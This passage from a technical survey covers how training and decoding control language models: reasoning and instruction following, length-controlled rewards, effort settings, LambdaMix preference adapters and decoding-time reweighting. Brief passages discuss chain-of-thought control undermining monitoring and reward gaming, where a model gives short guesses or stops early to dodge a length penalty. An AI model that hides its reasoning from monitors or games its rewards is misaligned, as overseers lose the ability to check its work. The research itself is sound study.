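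Reasoning can reduce compliance even without further training. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models the same instructions with and without a request to reason step by step before answering. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, and ComplexBench, whose instructions combine several dependent requirements. Reasoning lowered the IFEval scores of 13 of 14 models and the ComplexBench scores of all 14. On IFEval, Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Each model's weights stayed the same, so these drops come from the prompt rather than from reinforcement learning.

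Li and colleagues read the responses and found that reasoning helped with structural requirements such as valid JSON. It hurt compliance when the model focused on content and missed a simple rule, or added a helpful remark that broke one, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

They then looked for a cause in the model's attention. When a model predicts a token, each layer gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes, and the weights sum to one. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o find the words in each prompt that state a constraint, and computed the average weight on them:

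$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

Here *C* is the set of constraint tokens, and *a<sub>j</sub>* is the weight that layer *l* gives to token *j* at generation step *t*, averaged over the layer's attention heads. The researchers compared attention to the constraints during the final answer with and without prior reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this attention usually dropped after reasoning, and the drop was larger when reasoning hurt compliance than when it helped.

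Part of this drop occurs because attention weights sum to one, so any reasoning between the prompt and the answer tends to draw weight away from the whole prompt, including constraints that the model still obeys. The difference between the helped and harmed cases is more informative, but it is only a correlation, since the analysis observed attention without changing it.

In the two 2025 studies, Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between reasoning length and compliance, whereas Fu and colleagues found that compliance fell as reasoning grew longer. Problem difficulty could explain some of that fall, because harder problems need more reasoning and also had lower compliance. But compliance also fell when Fu and colleagues made a small model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it would have stopped.

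Li and colleagues tested four remedies. The most consistent was a separate classifier, trained for each model, that uses the instruction to determine whether the model should reason. It raised Llama 3 8B's IFEval score back to 69.7%. Asking the model to review and revise its answer raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 57.7% to 74.3%, compared with 63.6% without reasoning, but it lowered the scores of 10 of 14 models on ComplexBench.

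Newer work finds a smaller and more mixed effect. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) compares models with their built-in reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights and prompt the same. Turning it on lowered the IFEval scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.55 to 3.52 points. Of four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, three gained up to 3.33 points and one did not change. More prompts were affected than these small averages suggest, since 10% to 24% changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

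Whether reasoning helped depended on the type of constraint. In the Qwen3 models, it raised compliance by 5.3 points on constraints that require planning, such as counting or coordinating parts of the answer, but lowered it by 8.5 points on constraints of exact form, where one stray character means failure. Senthil Kumar defined these two groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally make the pattern suspect, but it also held in all four Hunyuan models. Much of the loss on exact form came from changes in answer length, and among pairs of answers of similar length the loss shrank to about two points. A developer who needs exact formatting therefore has reason to test the model with reasoning off, if it can be switched off.

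Current frontier models can usually follow precise instructions while reasoning, though some still do poorly. In May, the research institute Ai2 (2026) published scores for IFBench, its harder benchmark of checkable constraints, with prompts taken from real conversations. Grok 4.20 scored 82.9% in its reasoning mode and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, but three leading Claude models, including one near the top of a general capability index, scored only 54% to 59%. Declan Jackson of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training on coding and tool use. The scores cover only finished models, so they cannot show whether reinforcement learning raised or lowered any model's compliance.

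### Steering with examples

A user who wants an email in their own style may find it easier to paste in five old emails than to describe the style. Sorensen and colleagues use the term *in-context steerability* for a model's ability to change its output probabilities to fit new information like this in the prompt, even against its prior tendencies. They distinguish it from using examples to bring out something the model already knows, such as how to translate.

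They also define two properties that matter when a prompt has many good answers. *Output coverage* is how much of the range of valid answers the model produces over repeated attempts. *Distributional alignment* is how closely the model's probabilities match a target distribution. For example, if 30% of a population agrees with a statement, a model simulating that population should agree 30% of the time.

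Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks to test steerability, many of which involve predicting one person's answers from that person's earlier ones. They found that instruction tuning lowered accuracy mainly on these steerability tasks, which require the model to adapt. Across 76 comparisons of pretrained and instruction-tuned models on them, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. On eight ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, it lowered accuracy in 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8.

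The proposed remedy, Spectrum Tuning, uses only supervised training. It starts from the pretrained model and builds each training sequence from a task description and several examples of that task in random order. The model learns to predict only the outputs. It must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all plausible answers in the right proportions. For each later output, it can use the preceding examples to narrow the range. A fifth of the sequences omit the description, so the model must work from the examples alone.

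These are averages over the three model families, on tasks that Spectrum Tuning did not use in training:

| Measure | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability: accuracy on multiple choice, relative to Spectrum Tuning | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Steerability: prediction loss on multiple choice, relative to Spectrum Tuning (lower is better) | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
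| Coverage: distinct valid answers in 100 attempts, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Coverage: the same, with three examples added | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
| Alignment: distance from the target distribution (0 is a perfect match) | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

On these tasks the instruction-tuned models chose the right answer almost as often as the others, but their prediction loss was far higher because they were overconfident in their wrong answers. This overconfidence matters little to someone who wants one good reply, but a lot to someone who wants varied drafts or a simulated survey.

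Models trained with Spectrum Tuning did worse than instruction-tuned ones on general benchmarks and often failed to follow ordinary instructions such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the best single chat reply may fundamentally conflict with producing a faithful spread of replies. If so, developers may need a separate model for each.

Their comparison covers everything the developers did after pre-training, so it cannot separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of supervised training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) partly separates them by measuring how far each training stage narrowed the range of likely continuations in story writing. In OLMo 2 7B, supervised training narrowed it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%, while in the 13B version DPO had the larger effect (25.6%, against 14.9% for supervised training). In a separate set of models, supervised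 training caused the largest drop, and DPO and the reinforcement learning method PPO each narrowed the range further by similar amounts.

The strength of preference training also affects steerability. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) studied GPT-4.1 mini trained with DPO at several levels of reward pressure. Steerability fell below 25% at the highest level but stayed above 80% at the lowest. Even at the lowest level, the model's default answers had almost completely collapsed onto one side of each question. Uniform default answers are therefore a poor sign of whether a model can still be steered.

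Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at using information from its prompt, even when the model still seems to encode that information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked an Olmo 3 7B model through 2,400 steps of GRPO on programming problems, with no supervised stage beforehand. The model's accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51% on a test with a load of ten items, but a small classifier reading its activations showed no detectable decline. This suggests that the loss lay at least partly in how the model used the information, though it does not prove that the information stayed intact.

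### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A user may also want to control the reasoning that comes before the answer, for example to keep it short and cheap or in a language they can read. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, gave six open reasoning models 300 questions, each with one of six instructions, such as a word limit or capital letters only. They applied the same instructions once to the reasoning and once to the answer. On average, the models complied 57.3% of the time in the answer but only 15.6% in the reasoning. No model ever complied when asked to reason in JSON or in capitals.

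Length could explain some of this gap. At the 0.1% risk per token in the earlier example, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would comply 0.7% of the time, compared with 61% for a 500-token answer. Length can't explain the JSON failures, because there the model usually goes wrong from the start.

Some researchers consider a model's control over its reasoning undesirable, because people and monitoring software read the reasoning to oversee the model. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, frontier models followed instructions about their reasoning at most 15.4% of the time. OpenAI also tracked an Olmo 3 7B model during reinforcement learning on maths, and its compliance with such instructions fell more than tenfold. Because the drop occurred during reinforcement learning, supervised training doesn't explain it, but any increase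 in the length of the reasoning might.

The low scores of early 2026 no longer hold for every frontier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The news site Forkast gives the figures as 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol.

Training can teach this kind of compliance directly. Kwon and colleagues raised one model from 11% to 27% by supervised training on compliant examples. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, got much further by correcting only the points where the model goes wrong:

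1. The model starts reasoning under an instruction, for example to reason in Chinese.
2. An editor, which is either a script or GPT-5, finds the first violation, such as an opening word in English, and replaces as little text as possible. The average correction is shorter than two tokens.
3. The model continues from the corrected text, and the editor looks for the next violation. After ten edits without success, the researchers discard the example.
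4. Training raises the probability of the corrected tokens alone.

If *s* is the text up to a violation and *y*\* the correction, training minimises

$$\ell_{\text{edit}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[-\log \pi(y^{*} \mid s)\big]$$

A KL penalty on the text between corrections keeps the rest of the model's behaviour close to the original. The offline version collects all its edits once, from the starting model. The online version keeps generating new reasoning during training, so its edits address the mistakes the model currently makes.

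Yakovleva and colleagues compared both versions with three alternatives on Qwen3-32B. All figures are percentages.

| Training | ReasonIF instructions | Unseen instructions | Olympiad maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Supervised, on the full edited reasoning | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| Supervised, on GPT-5's full responses | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| GRPO, with a reward for compliance | 64 | 30 | 60 |
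| Offline edits | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Online edits | 97 | 34 | 59 |

GRPO raised compliance from 13% to 64%, so reinforcement learning does not inherently weaken compliance. However, GRPO depends on the model complying occasionally. Qwen3-32B never reasoned in JSON before or after GRPO, probably because every attempt in a group earned the same zero reward. Editing an attempt supplies the correct text even when every attempt fails. Training the model to copy GPT-5's complete responses also worked, but it lowered the model's score on olympiad problems by 18 points.

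The online version scored highest on the six kinds of instruction used in training, but the offline version scored highest on three new kinds, such as comparing two approaches before choosing one. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that online training gradually narrows to the remaining errors on the six familiar kinds, while the offline edits preserve the original variety of mistakes. Without the KL penalty, the offline version's score on new instructions fell from 68% to 30%, although its score on familiar ones barely changed. The online version also scored highest with a second model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, at 96%, but the researchers did not test that model on new instructions.

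Controlling a model's reasoning can improve compliance in its answer. Yakovleva and colleagues used online edits to teach Qwen3-32B to draft an answer while reasoning, check it against the constraint and revise it if necessary. On IFEval prompts with a single constraint of a kind used in training, compliance rose from 85% to 96%. On prompts with other kinds of constraint, it fell from 93% to 91%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model often failed to notice its mistakes, flagging and revising only 18% of the 631 drafts that broke a constraint. Of those revisions, 62% succeeded, so it repaired about one faulty draft in nine.

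## Training a model with adjustable settings

A developer who needs more reliable control than a prompt gives can build a setting into the model during training. The reward then depends on a value that changes from one training example to the next, and users choose the value after training. If *c* is that value, training looks for one policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,c}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)}\big[r(x,y,c)\big]\Big]$$

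usually with a KL penalty as before. The best response to a prompt now changes with *c*, so one network has to learn a whole family of policies. *LACONIC* (2026), by contrast, fixes the length limit during training, and its experiments needed one training run for each of four limits between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens.

Length is the simplest setting to build in, because the reward needs no judge.

### Requesting a length without training for it

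Many reasoning models barely respond to a length request in the prompt. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and asked it to keep its reasoning within 100 tokens of a budget, which ranged from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. The model used about 8,000 tokens each time. Raising the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 made responses about 20% longer, and going from 2,000 to 32,000 added only 5%. Marjanović and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since R1's training rewarded correct answers in the right format regardless of length.

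A newer and much smaller model kept to its token budget only slightly better on primary-school maths. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when told to use 256, and 735 when told to use 1,024. Quadrupling the requested length made the reasoning about 70% longer. Accuracy on these problems was the same at every budget.

### A reward for hitting the requested length

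Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the length request into both the prompt and the reward. They added a sentence such as "Think for 1,250 tokens" to each maths problem, with the number drawn at random from 100 to 4,000. The reward was

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,\lvert n_{\text{target}} - n_y \rvert, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n*<sub>target</sub> is the requested number of tokens, and *n<sub>y</sub>* is the number the model generated. At this value of α, the reward for a correct answer equals the penalty for missing the target by 3,333 tokens. Training limited responses to about 4,000 tokens, so a correct answer of the wrong length nearly always received a higher reward than a wrong answer of the right length.

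Aggarwal and Welleck call the resulting model L1-Exact. They then trained it further to treat the number as an upper limit, which produced L1-Max. The reward for an upper limit multiplies correctness by a length score:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n_{\text{target}} - n_y) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

Here "clip" keeps the score between 0 and 1. If the prompt asks for 1,000 tokens, the two formulas give these rewards:

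| Response | Exact length | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.40 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.15 | 0 |

GRPO can magnify the small penalty for narrowly missing the target length. Suppose four attempts at an easy problem are all correct and use 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 tokens. Their rewards run only from 1.00 down to 0.91, but GRPO standardises them within the group, which gives scores of about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training then pushes as hard toward the right length as it would toward the right answer in a group that mixed correct and incorrect attempts.

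The starting model was DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model already trained with reinforcement learning on maths. Training L1-Exact took 700 further steps of GRPO, and training L1-Max took another 120.

L1-Exact missed the requested length on maths by an average of only 3%, but in that figure responses that are too long cancel out those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which squares each miss before averaging and so prevents this, was 18%, or roughly 180 tokens on a request for 1,000. Both errors were larger on subjects outside the training data. Another 500 steps reduced most of them (all figures are percentages of the requested length):

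| Test | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Average, after 500 more steps | Root-mean-square, after 500 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 3.0 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| General reasoning | 21.2 | 31.4 | 10.9 | 16.8 |
| General knowledge | 40.5 | 42.6 | 23.6 | 33.5 |

On general knowledge questions, the errors were largest when the requested length was long, probably because these questions don't need 3,600 tokens of reasoning. The extra training also slightly lowered accuracy at long lengths.

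To measure how much length control reduced accuracy, Aggarwal and Welleck trained the same starting model with the same 4,000-token cap but no length requests. L1-Exact scored about 1% lower than this version, and L1-Max matched it. The cap itself also reduced accuracy. On AIME 2025, the original model solved 27.3% of the problems, the version with the cap solved 25.4%, and L1-Exact solved 22.5%.

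The benefit was greatest at short lengths. An earlier method, S1, leaves the model unchanged and uses software to cut the reasoning off at the limit, or to add the word "Wait" if the model stops too soon. With 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1 solved 20 to 25 percentage points more problems than S1 did with the same starting model. S1 often cuts a calculation off halfway, whereas L1 has learned to finish within the limit. L1's accuracy still rises by about the same amount each time the length doubles. In one of the paper's examples, L1-Exact added 104,976 and 186,624 with 512 tokens, got 391,600, and gave a wrong answer. With 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum, 291,600. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones.

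### How the reward can go wrong

Marjanović and colleagues tried a similar reward and found that its form matters a great deal. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 3B, a pretrained model, rather than DeepSeek-R1, on a puzzle where the model must write an equation using given numbers. The prompt stated a token budget, and they added one of two length rewards to the usual rewards for correctness and format. The first gave 1 to any response under the budget, and the second gave 1 to any response within 100 tokens of the budget.

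Only the second reward made the model follow the budget consistently. With the first, responses became very short, which kept them within budget but made them unhelpful. This was probably because the length reward was worth as much as the correctness reward, and the model could earn it with a short guess. L1-Max also treats the budget as a maximum, but it multiplies the two rewards, so a short wrong answer earns nothing.

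*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a problem with training a controller agent to manage a model's reasoning. If training only penalises going over budget, the controller can avoid the penalty by stopping before it has solved a question. The remedy is a reward that also penalises unused budget when the answer is wrong.

In the puzzle experiment, only the successful reward led to higher accuracy when the prompt allowed more reasoning. Accuracy was still lower than that of a model trained without any length reward.

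### Reminders during generation

L1 receives its length request only at the start and has to keep track of its progress over thousands of tokens. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds reminders, using software that inserts a special control token at every eighth of the budget. A response with a budget of 2,000 tokens therefore gets one every 250 tokens. Each of the eight control tokens always marks the same fraction of the budget, whatever the budget's size.

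The model first learns what the tokens mean from about 41,000 worked solutions with the tokens already inserted. GRPO then rewards correctness (with a weight of 0.7), format (0.15) and length (0.15). For a budget *B* and a response of length *n<sub>y</sub>*, the length reward is

$$\max\!\left(1 - \gamma\left(\frac{B - n_y}{B}\right)^{2},\; 0\right)$$

where γ is 1 for responses within the budget and 16 for those over it. With a budget of 2,000, a response of 1,500 tokens gets 0.94 and one of 2,500 gets nothing. Training starts with a budget of 6,000 tokens, moves down through 4,000 and 3,000 to 2,000, and ends with a mixture of all four.

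Wen and colleagues tracked these stages on 500 maths problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. All figures are percentages.

| Stage completed | Finished within 2,000 tokens | Finished within 4,000 tokens | Accuracy at 2,000 | Accuracy at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 6,000 only | 47.0 | 67.8 | 79.6 | 84.6 |
| Down to 2,000 | 86.8 | 95.4 | 83.6 | 85.2 |
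| Mixture of budgets | 79.8 | 95.4 | 81.6 | 87.4 |

Training on small budgets taught the model to finish on time. After training on the final mixture, it finished on time less often at 2,000 tokens but was more accurate at 10,000. Accuracy changed much less than the share of responses that finished on time, because the software cut off any response that reached the limit and prompted the model for a final answer. After the first stage, only 47.0% of responses finished within 2,000 tokens but 79.6% were correct, so at least 32.6% of all responses were correct despite being cut off.

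On this test and another of moderate difficulty, BudgetThinker was on average 4.2% more accurate than the original models. On AIME 2024, which is harder, the 1.5B version gained 1.5 points with a budget of 2,000 tokens and nothing with 10,000. The reminders contributed to the gains, since a version trained without control tokens did worse. Versions with more frequent control tokens also did worse. Wen and colleagues compared their method with ThinkPrune, which also uses GRPO, but not with L1, so it is unclear how much adding reminders to L1's reward would help.

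### Settings in commercial models

Commercial models let users choose a level of effort rather than a token count. As of November 2026, OpenAI's documentation lists seven levels of reasoning effort: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Each model accepts only some of them. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept "none". Within a level, the models use more tokens on complex tasks than on simple ones. A separate "pro" mode does more work at any level and costs more.

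Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also offers an effort setting, which controls how many tokens Claude uses in a response and ranges from low to max. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon, states that Claude always thinks before answering at the default level, high. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, however, states that Claude determines for each request whether to think, and that no level guarantees it will.

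Google's Gemini 3 models have a thinking level setting, which can be low, medium or high for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes the levels as "relative guidelines" that do not guarantee a specific number of tokens.

A developer who needs a firm limit can set a maximum number of output tokens, but this only cuts the response off. In OpenAI's models, the maximum covers both the hidden reasoning and the visible answer, so a response can reach it before any of the answer appears, and the customer still pays. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes a separate verbosity setting for GPT-5, which controls the length of the visible answer and has low, medium and high levels.

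### From one number to competing objectives

A program can check whether a response meets a requested length, but helpfulness and caution have no such target. Increasing one often reduces the other, so the useful setting is the balance between them.

Researchers began by training models on labelled text. CTRL, a language model that Salesforce released in 2019, learned from documents that began with a control code for their source or subject, such as "Wikipedia" or "Reviews". A user could then start a prompt with a code to get text of that kind. (A later section covers other controls built in during pretraining.) Karouzos and Aletras (2026) describe the methods that followed in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. SteerLM (2023) applied supervised training to responses labelled with attributes, so that users could request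 those attributes. Rewards-in-Context (2024) put the desired reward scores into the prompt.

With either method, a user can request a combination of scores that no response could achieve, such as top scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness on a question the model should refuse. In later methods, users therefore specify their priorities instead, using the preference weights *w* from the first section. Any set of weights corresponds to some compromise, though the user cannot tell in advance what scores it will produce.

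Rewarded soups (2023) trains a separate model for each reward and averages their parameters. For *w* = (0.7, 0.3), each parameter is 0.7 times its value in the first model plus 0.3 times its value in the second. Changing the balance needs no further training, but the method never trains the averaged model, so its quality depends on how well the two sets of parameters combine. Conditional language policy (2024) instead trains one model across different values of *w*. It gives *w* to the model through the prompt or a mixture of parameters, and uses the same *w* to weight the rewards. Panacea (2024) also uses *w* in both places, but gives it to the model by scaling a few dedicated directions within the parameters. The next section covers another approach, which keeps the models separate and combines their next-token predictions.

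### LambdaMix step by step

Karouzos and Aletras's own method, LambdaMix, published in November 2026, trains such blends with GRPO. It relies on low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a model's large weight matrices. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 adapter represents a change to it as the product of two thin matrices with about 65,000 entries in total, and training adjusts only those. LambdaMix has one adapter per objective and works as follows:

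1. Choose preference weights, for example 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. Training begins with equal weights and gradually introduces more lopsided ones.

2. Mix the adapters in those proportions. If *W*<sub>0</sub> is a frozen weight matrix of the original model and *B<sub>t</sub>A<sub>t</sub>* is the adapter for objective *t*, the layer uses

$$W(w) = W_0 + 16\sum_{t} w_t B_t A_t$$

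where 16 is a fixed scaling constant. The adapters start at zero effect, so at first the model behaves like the original at every setting.

3. Generate eight responses to a prompt with the mixed model, and score each on every objective.

4. Standardise the scores on each objective separately, as GRPO does with a single reward.

5. Add up the standardised scores, using the same weights *w* that mixed the adapters:

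$$U_i = \sum_{t} w_t\,\frac{R_{t,i} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here *R<sub>t,i</sub>* is the score of response *i* on objective *t*, and *μ<sub>t</sub>* and *σ<sub>t</sub>* are the group's average and standard deviation.

6. Standardise these totals across the batch of 64 responses and update the adapters with GRPO, under a KL penalty. Every adapter with a weight above zero learns from the combined score, so the helpfulness adapter also learns from harmlessness.

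After training, the user supplies *w*, the software mixes the adapters, and the model generates without any reward model.

Standardising the scores in step 4 keeps the objective with the larger numbers from dominating. Suppose a group has three responses with helpfulness scores of 1, 2 and 3 and harmlessness scores of 30, 10 and 20. The averages are 2 and 20, and the standard deviations are 1 and 10.

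| Response | Raw scores | Standardised scores | Total, *w* = (0.7, 0.3) | Total, *w* = (0.3, 0.7) | Raw total, (0.7, 0.3) | Raw total, (0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 30 | −1, 1 | −0.4 | **0.4** | **9.7** | **21.3** |
| Second | 2, 10 | 0, −1 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Third | 3, 20 | 1, 0 | **0.7** | 0.3 | 8.1 | 14.9 |

With standardised scores, the third response ranks highest when helpfulness has more weight than harmlessness, and the first ranks highest when harmlessness has more. With raw scores, the first ranks highest in both cases, and the third would rank above it only if the weight on helpfulness exceeded 0.83.

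A drawback of standardising is that it stretches small differences as well as shrinking large ones. If all the responses were almost equally harmless, tiny differences in harmlessness would count as much as large differences in helpfulness. The weights therefore do not represent a fixed trade-off between the two objectives.

### Measuring an adjustable balance

Karouzos and Aletras tested each adjustable model at 11 settings, varying the weight on the first objective from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and used three main measures.

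*Hypervolume* measures how good the available compromises are. Each setting is a point on a plot with one objective on each axis, and it covers the rectangle between that point and a fixed reference point at the bottom left. The hypervolume is the total area covered, counting overlaps once. If the reference point is (0, 0), settings that score (0.9, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.9) each cover 0.54 and share 0.36, so together they cover 0.72. A model with a single fixed setting at (0.9, 0.9) would cover 0.81, so a high hypervolume doesn't show that a model is controllable.

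*Span* is the difference between the highest and lowest average score on one objective across the settings, and shows how much the user can change that score. A *reversal* is a step at which raising an objective's weight lowered its average score. A setting with no effect would produce about five reversals in ten steps by chance.

The main test used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions that includes harmful requests, and learned reward models for both scores. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

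| Method | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span | Reversals (helpfulness, harmlessness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1, 0 |
| Weights stated in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 3, 2 |
| Hierarchical mixture of experts | 0.760 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 5, 3 |
| Averaged parameters, as in rewarded soups | 0.743 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 3, 1 |
| Panacea | 0.691 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 5, 5 |
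| Original model | 0.685 | 0 | 0 | – |

Adjusting LambdaMix's weights changed helpfulness over a range about six times as wide as stating the weights in the prompt did, and raising a weight almost always moved the average score in the intended direction. Panacea's settings had no clear effect here, but Karouzos and Aletras had adapted it to GRPO, so this result may not reflect the original method. Much of LambdaMix's lead in hypervolume comes from better responses rather than more control. Its middle setting alone has a hypervolume of about 0.787, which is more than all 11 settings of the prompted version combined.

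Average scores can hide how individual responses vary. The model declined to answer a question about manipulation techniques in marketing when all the weight was on harmlessness. It explained false scarcity with a warning when the weights were equal, and described misleading price comparisons when all the weight was on helpfulness. Across these three responses, the helpfulness score rose from 4.7 to 5.7 to 8.0, while the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8.

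To find out why the method works, Karouzos and Aletras retrained the model with either the reward weights or the adapter mixture held fixed. When they varied the mixture but kept the reward weights equal, the helpfulness span fell from 1.93 to 0.12, because every mixture learned to strike the same balance between rewards. When they varied only the reward weights, the span was 0.14, because a single mixture had to serve every balance. The user's setting has little effect unless training pairs each mixture with its own reward weights.

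The method also worked with rewards that a program can check. Karouzos and Aletras added two constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, to primary-school maths problems, and used correctness and compliance with the constraints as the objectives. On Qwen3.6-27B, moving all the weight from compliance to correctness raised accuracy from 47.0% to 95.3% and lowered compliance from 97.8% to 74.5%, with neither trend reversing along the way. The user can therefore choose this balance, which was a by-product of training on maths alone in the previous section's experiments.

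### Where LambdaMix falls behind

On Olmo 3 7B, however, the hierarchical mixture of experts had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix on both tasks, with 0.784 against 0.763 for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 0.558 against 0.529 for maths with constraints. It also had wider spans on both. This method trains a separate adapter for each objective, merges them into a third, and then trains a router to choose among them. The Olmo model had only been pretrained, while the Qwen models had already learned to follow instructions, so Olmo had much more to learn about each objective. That may favour specialised adapters, though the experiments did not test this explanation.

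In a third task, the two larger Qwen models had to rewrite online comments to give fewer clues about the writer's age, job or other attributes while keeping their wording. On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.386, behind the mixture of experts (0.429) and averaged parameters (0.419). Without the separate standardisation of each objective, it led with 0.438. Standardising helped all four models on helpfulness and harmlessness, two of four on maths with constraints, and neither of the two on rewriting. It seems most useful when the rewards have very different scales, and a developer can test LambdaMix with and without it.

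The results also depend on the scorers. For the rewriting task, the same program and language model that supplied the training rewards also scored the final test, so some of the gain may come from exploiting their mistakes. Learned models, rather than people, scored helpfulness and harmlessness. All three tasks had only two objectives, so it is not yet clear how well the mixing would work with five or ten.

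Training LambdaMix took one run and 32,000 generated responses, compared with three runs and 96,000 responses for the mixture of experts. Training five separate models with fixed weights took 160,000 responses and gave users only five settings to choose from. LambdaMix's two adapters add 13.2 million parameters to Qwen3.5-9B, about 0.15% of the model's size.

A setting that lets users ask for more caution also lets them ask for less. Karouzos and Aletras recommend that developers test the available settings for harmful outputs and restrict those settings where necessary. A company that hosts the model can accept only part of the range, such as weights on harmlessness above 0.4. But if it releases the adapters for download, users can mix them however they like.

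## Reweighting next-token probabilities during generation

A developer who cannot retrain a model, or who wants to change a setting from one answer to the next, can adjust the next-token probabilities without changing the weights. The methods differ mainly in how they determine which tokens make the attribute being controlled more likely.

### The first methods

The idea is older than chat models. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a text *y* given an attribute *c* is proportional to the text's ordinary probability times the probability that such a text has the attribute:

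$$P(y \mid c) \propto P(y)\,P(c \mid y)$$

A much smaller model can steer the main language model toward text with a desired attribute. PPLM (2020) used a classifier to adjust the language model's activations at each step, so it is also a forerunner of activation steering. GeDi and FUDGE, both from 2021, changed only the output probabilities. GeDi used a small language model that could generate text of a given class and could score every possible next token in one pass. FUDGE used a classifier that predicted from an unfinished text whether the finished text would have the attribute. DExperts (2021) used two small language models, an "expert" trained on text with the attribute and an "anti-expert" trained on text without it, and added the expert's logits minus the anti-expert's to those of the main model.

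The compute these methods need depends on the relative sizes of the main and helper models. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) calculated how much compute their method, RAD, uses for generation relative to the main model alone, with GPT-2 Small as the helper.

| Method | Main model: GPT-2 Large | Main model: LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 4.0× | 4.00× |
| GeDi | 1.9× | 1.01× |
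| DExperts | 3.0× | 1.02× |
| RAD | 3.4× | 1.03× |

A small helper model adds almost no computation to running a large model. PPLM is the exception because it has to modify the large model's activations.

### Changing β after training

After reinforcement learning, the difference between a model's probabilities and those of the reference model contains information about the reward. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to strengthen or weaken the effect of the training after it is finished.

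Write *π*<sub>β</sub> for the optimal policy at KL penalty *β*. Rearranging the closed-form solution gives

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right) = Z(x)\,\frac{\pi_{\beta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The ratio of the two models' probabilities therefore equals the reward factor of each response, apart from *Z(x)*, which is the same for every response to the prompt. Raising the reward factor to the power *λ* gives exp(*λr*/*β*), which is the reward factor of a model trained with a KL penalty of *β*/*λ*. Substituting the ratio, and dropping the constant because the probabilities have to sum to one anyway, gives

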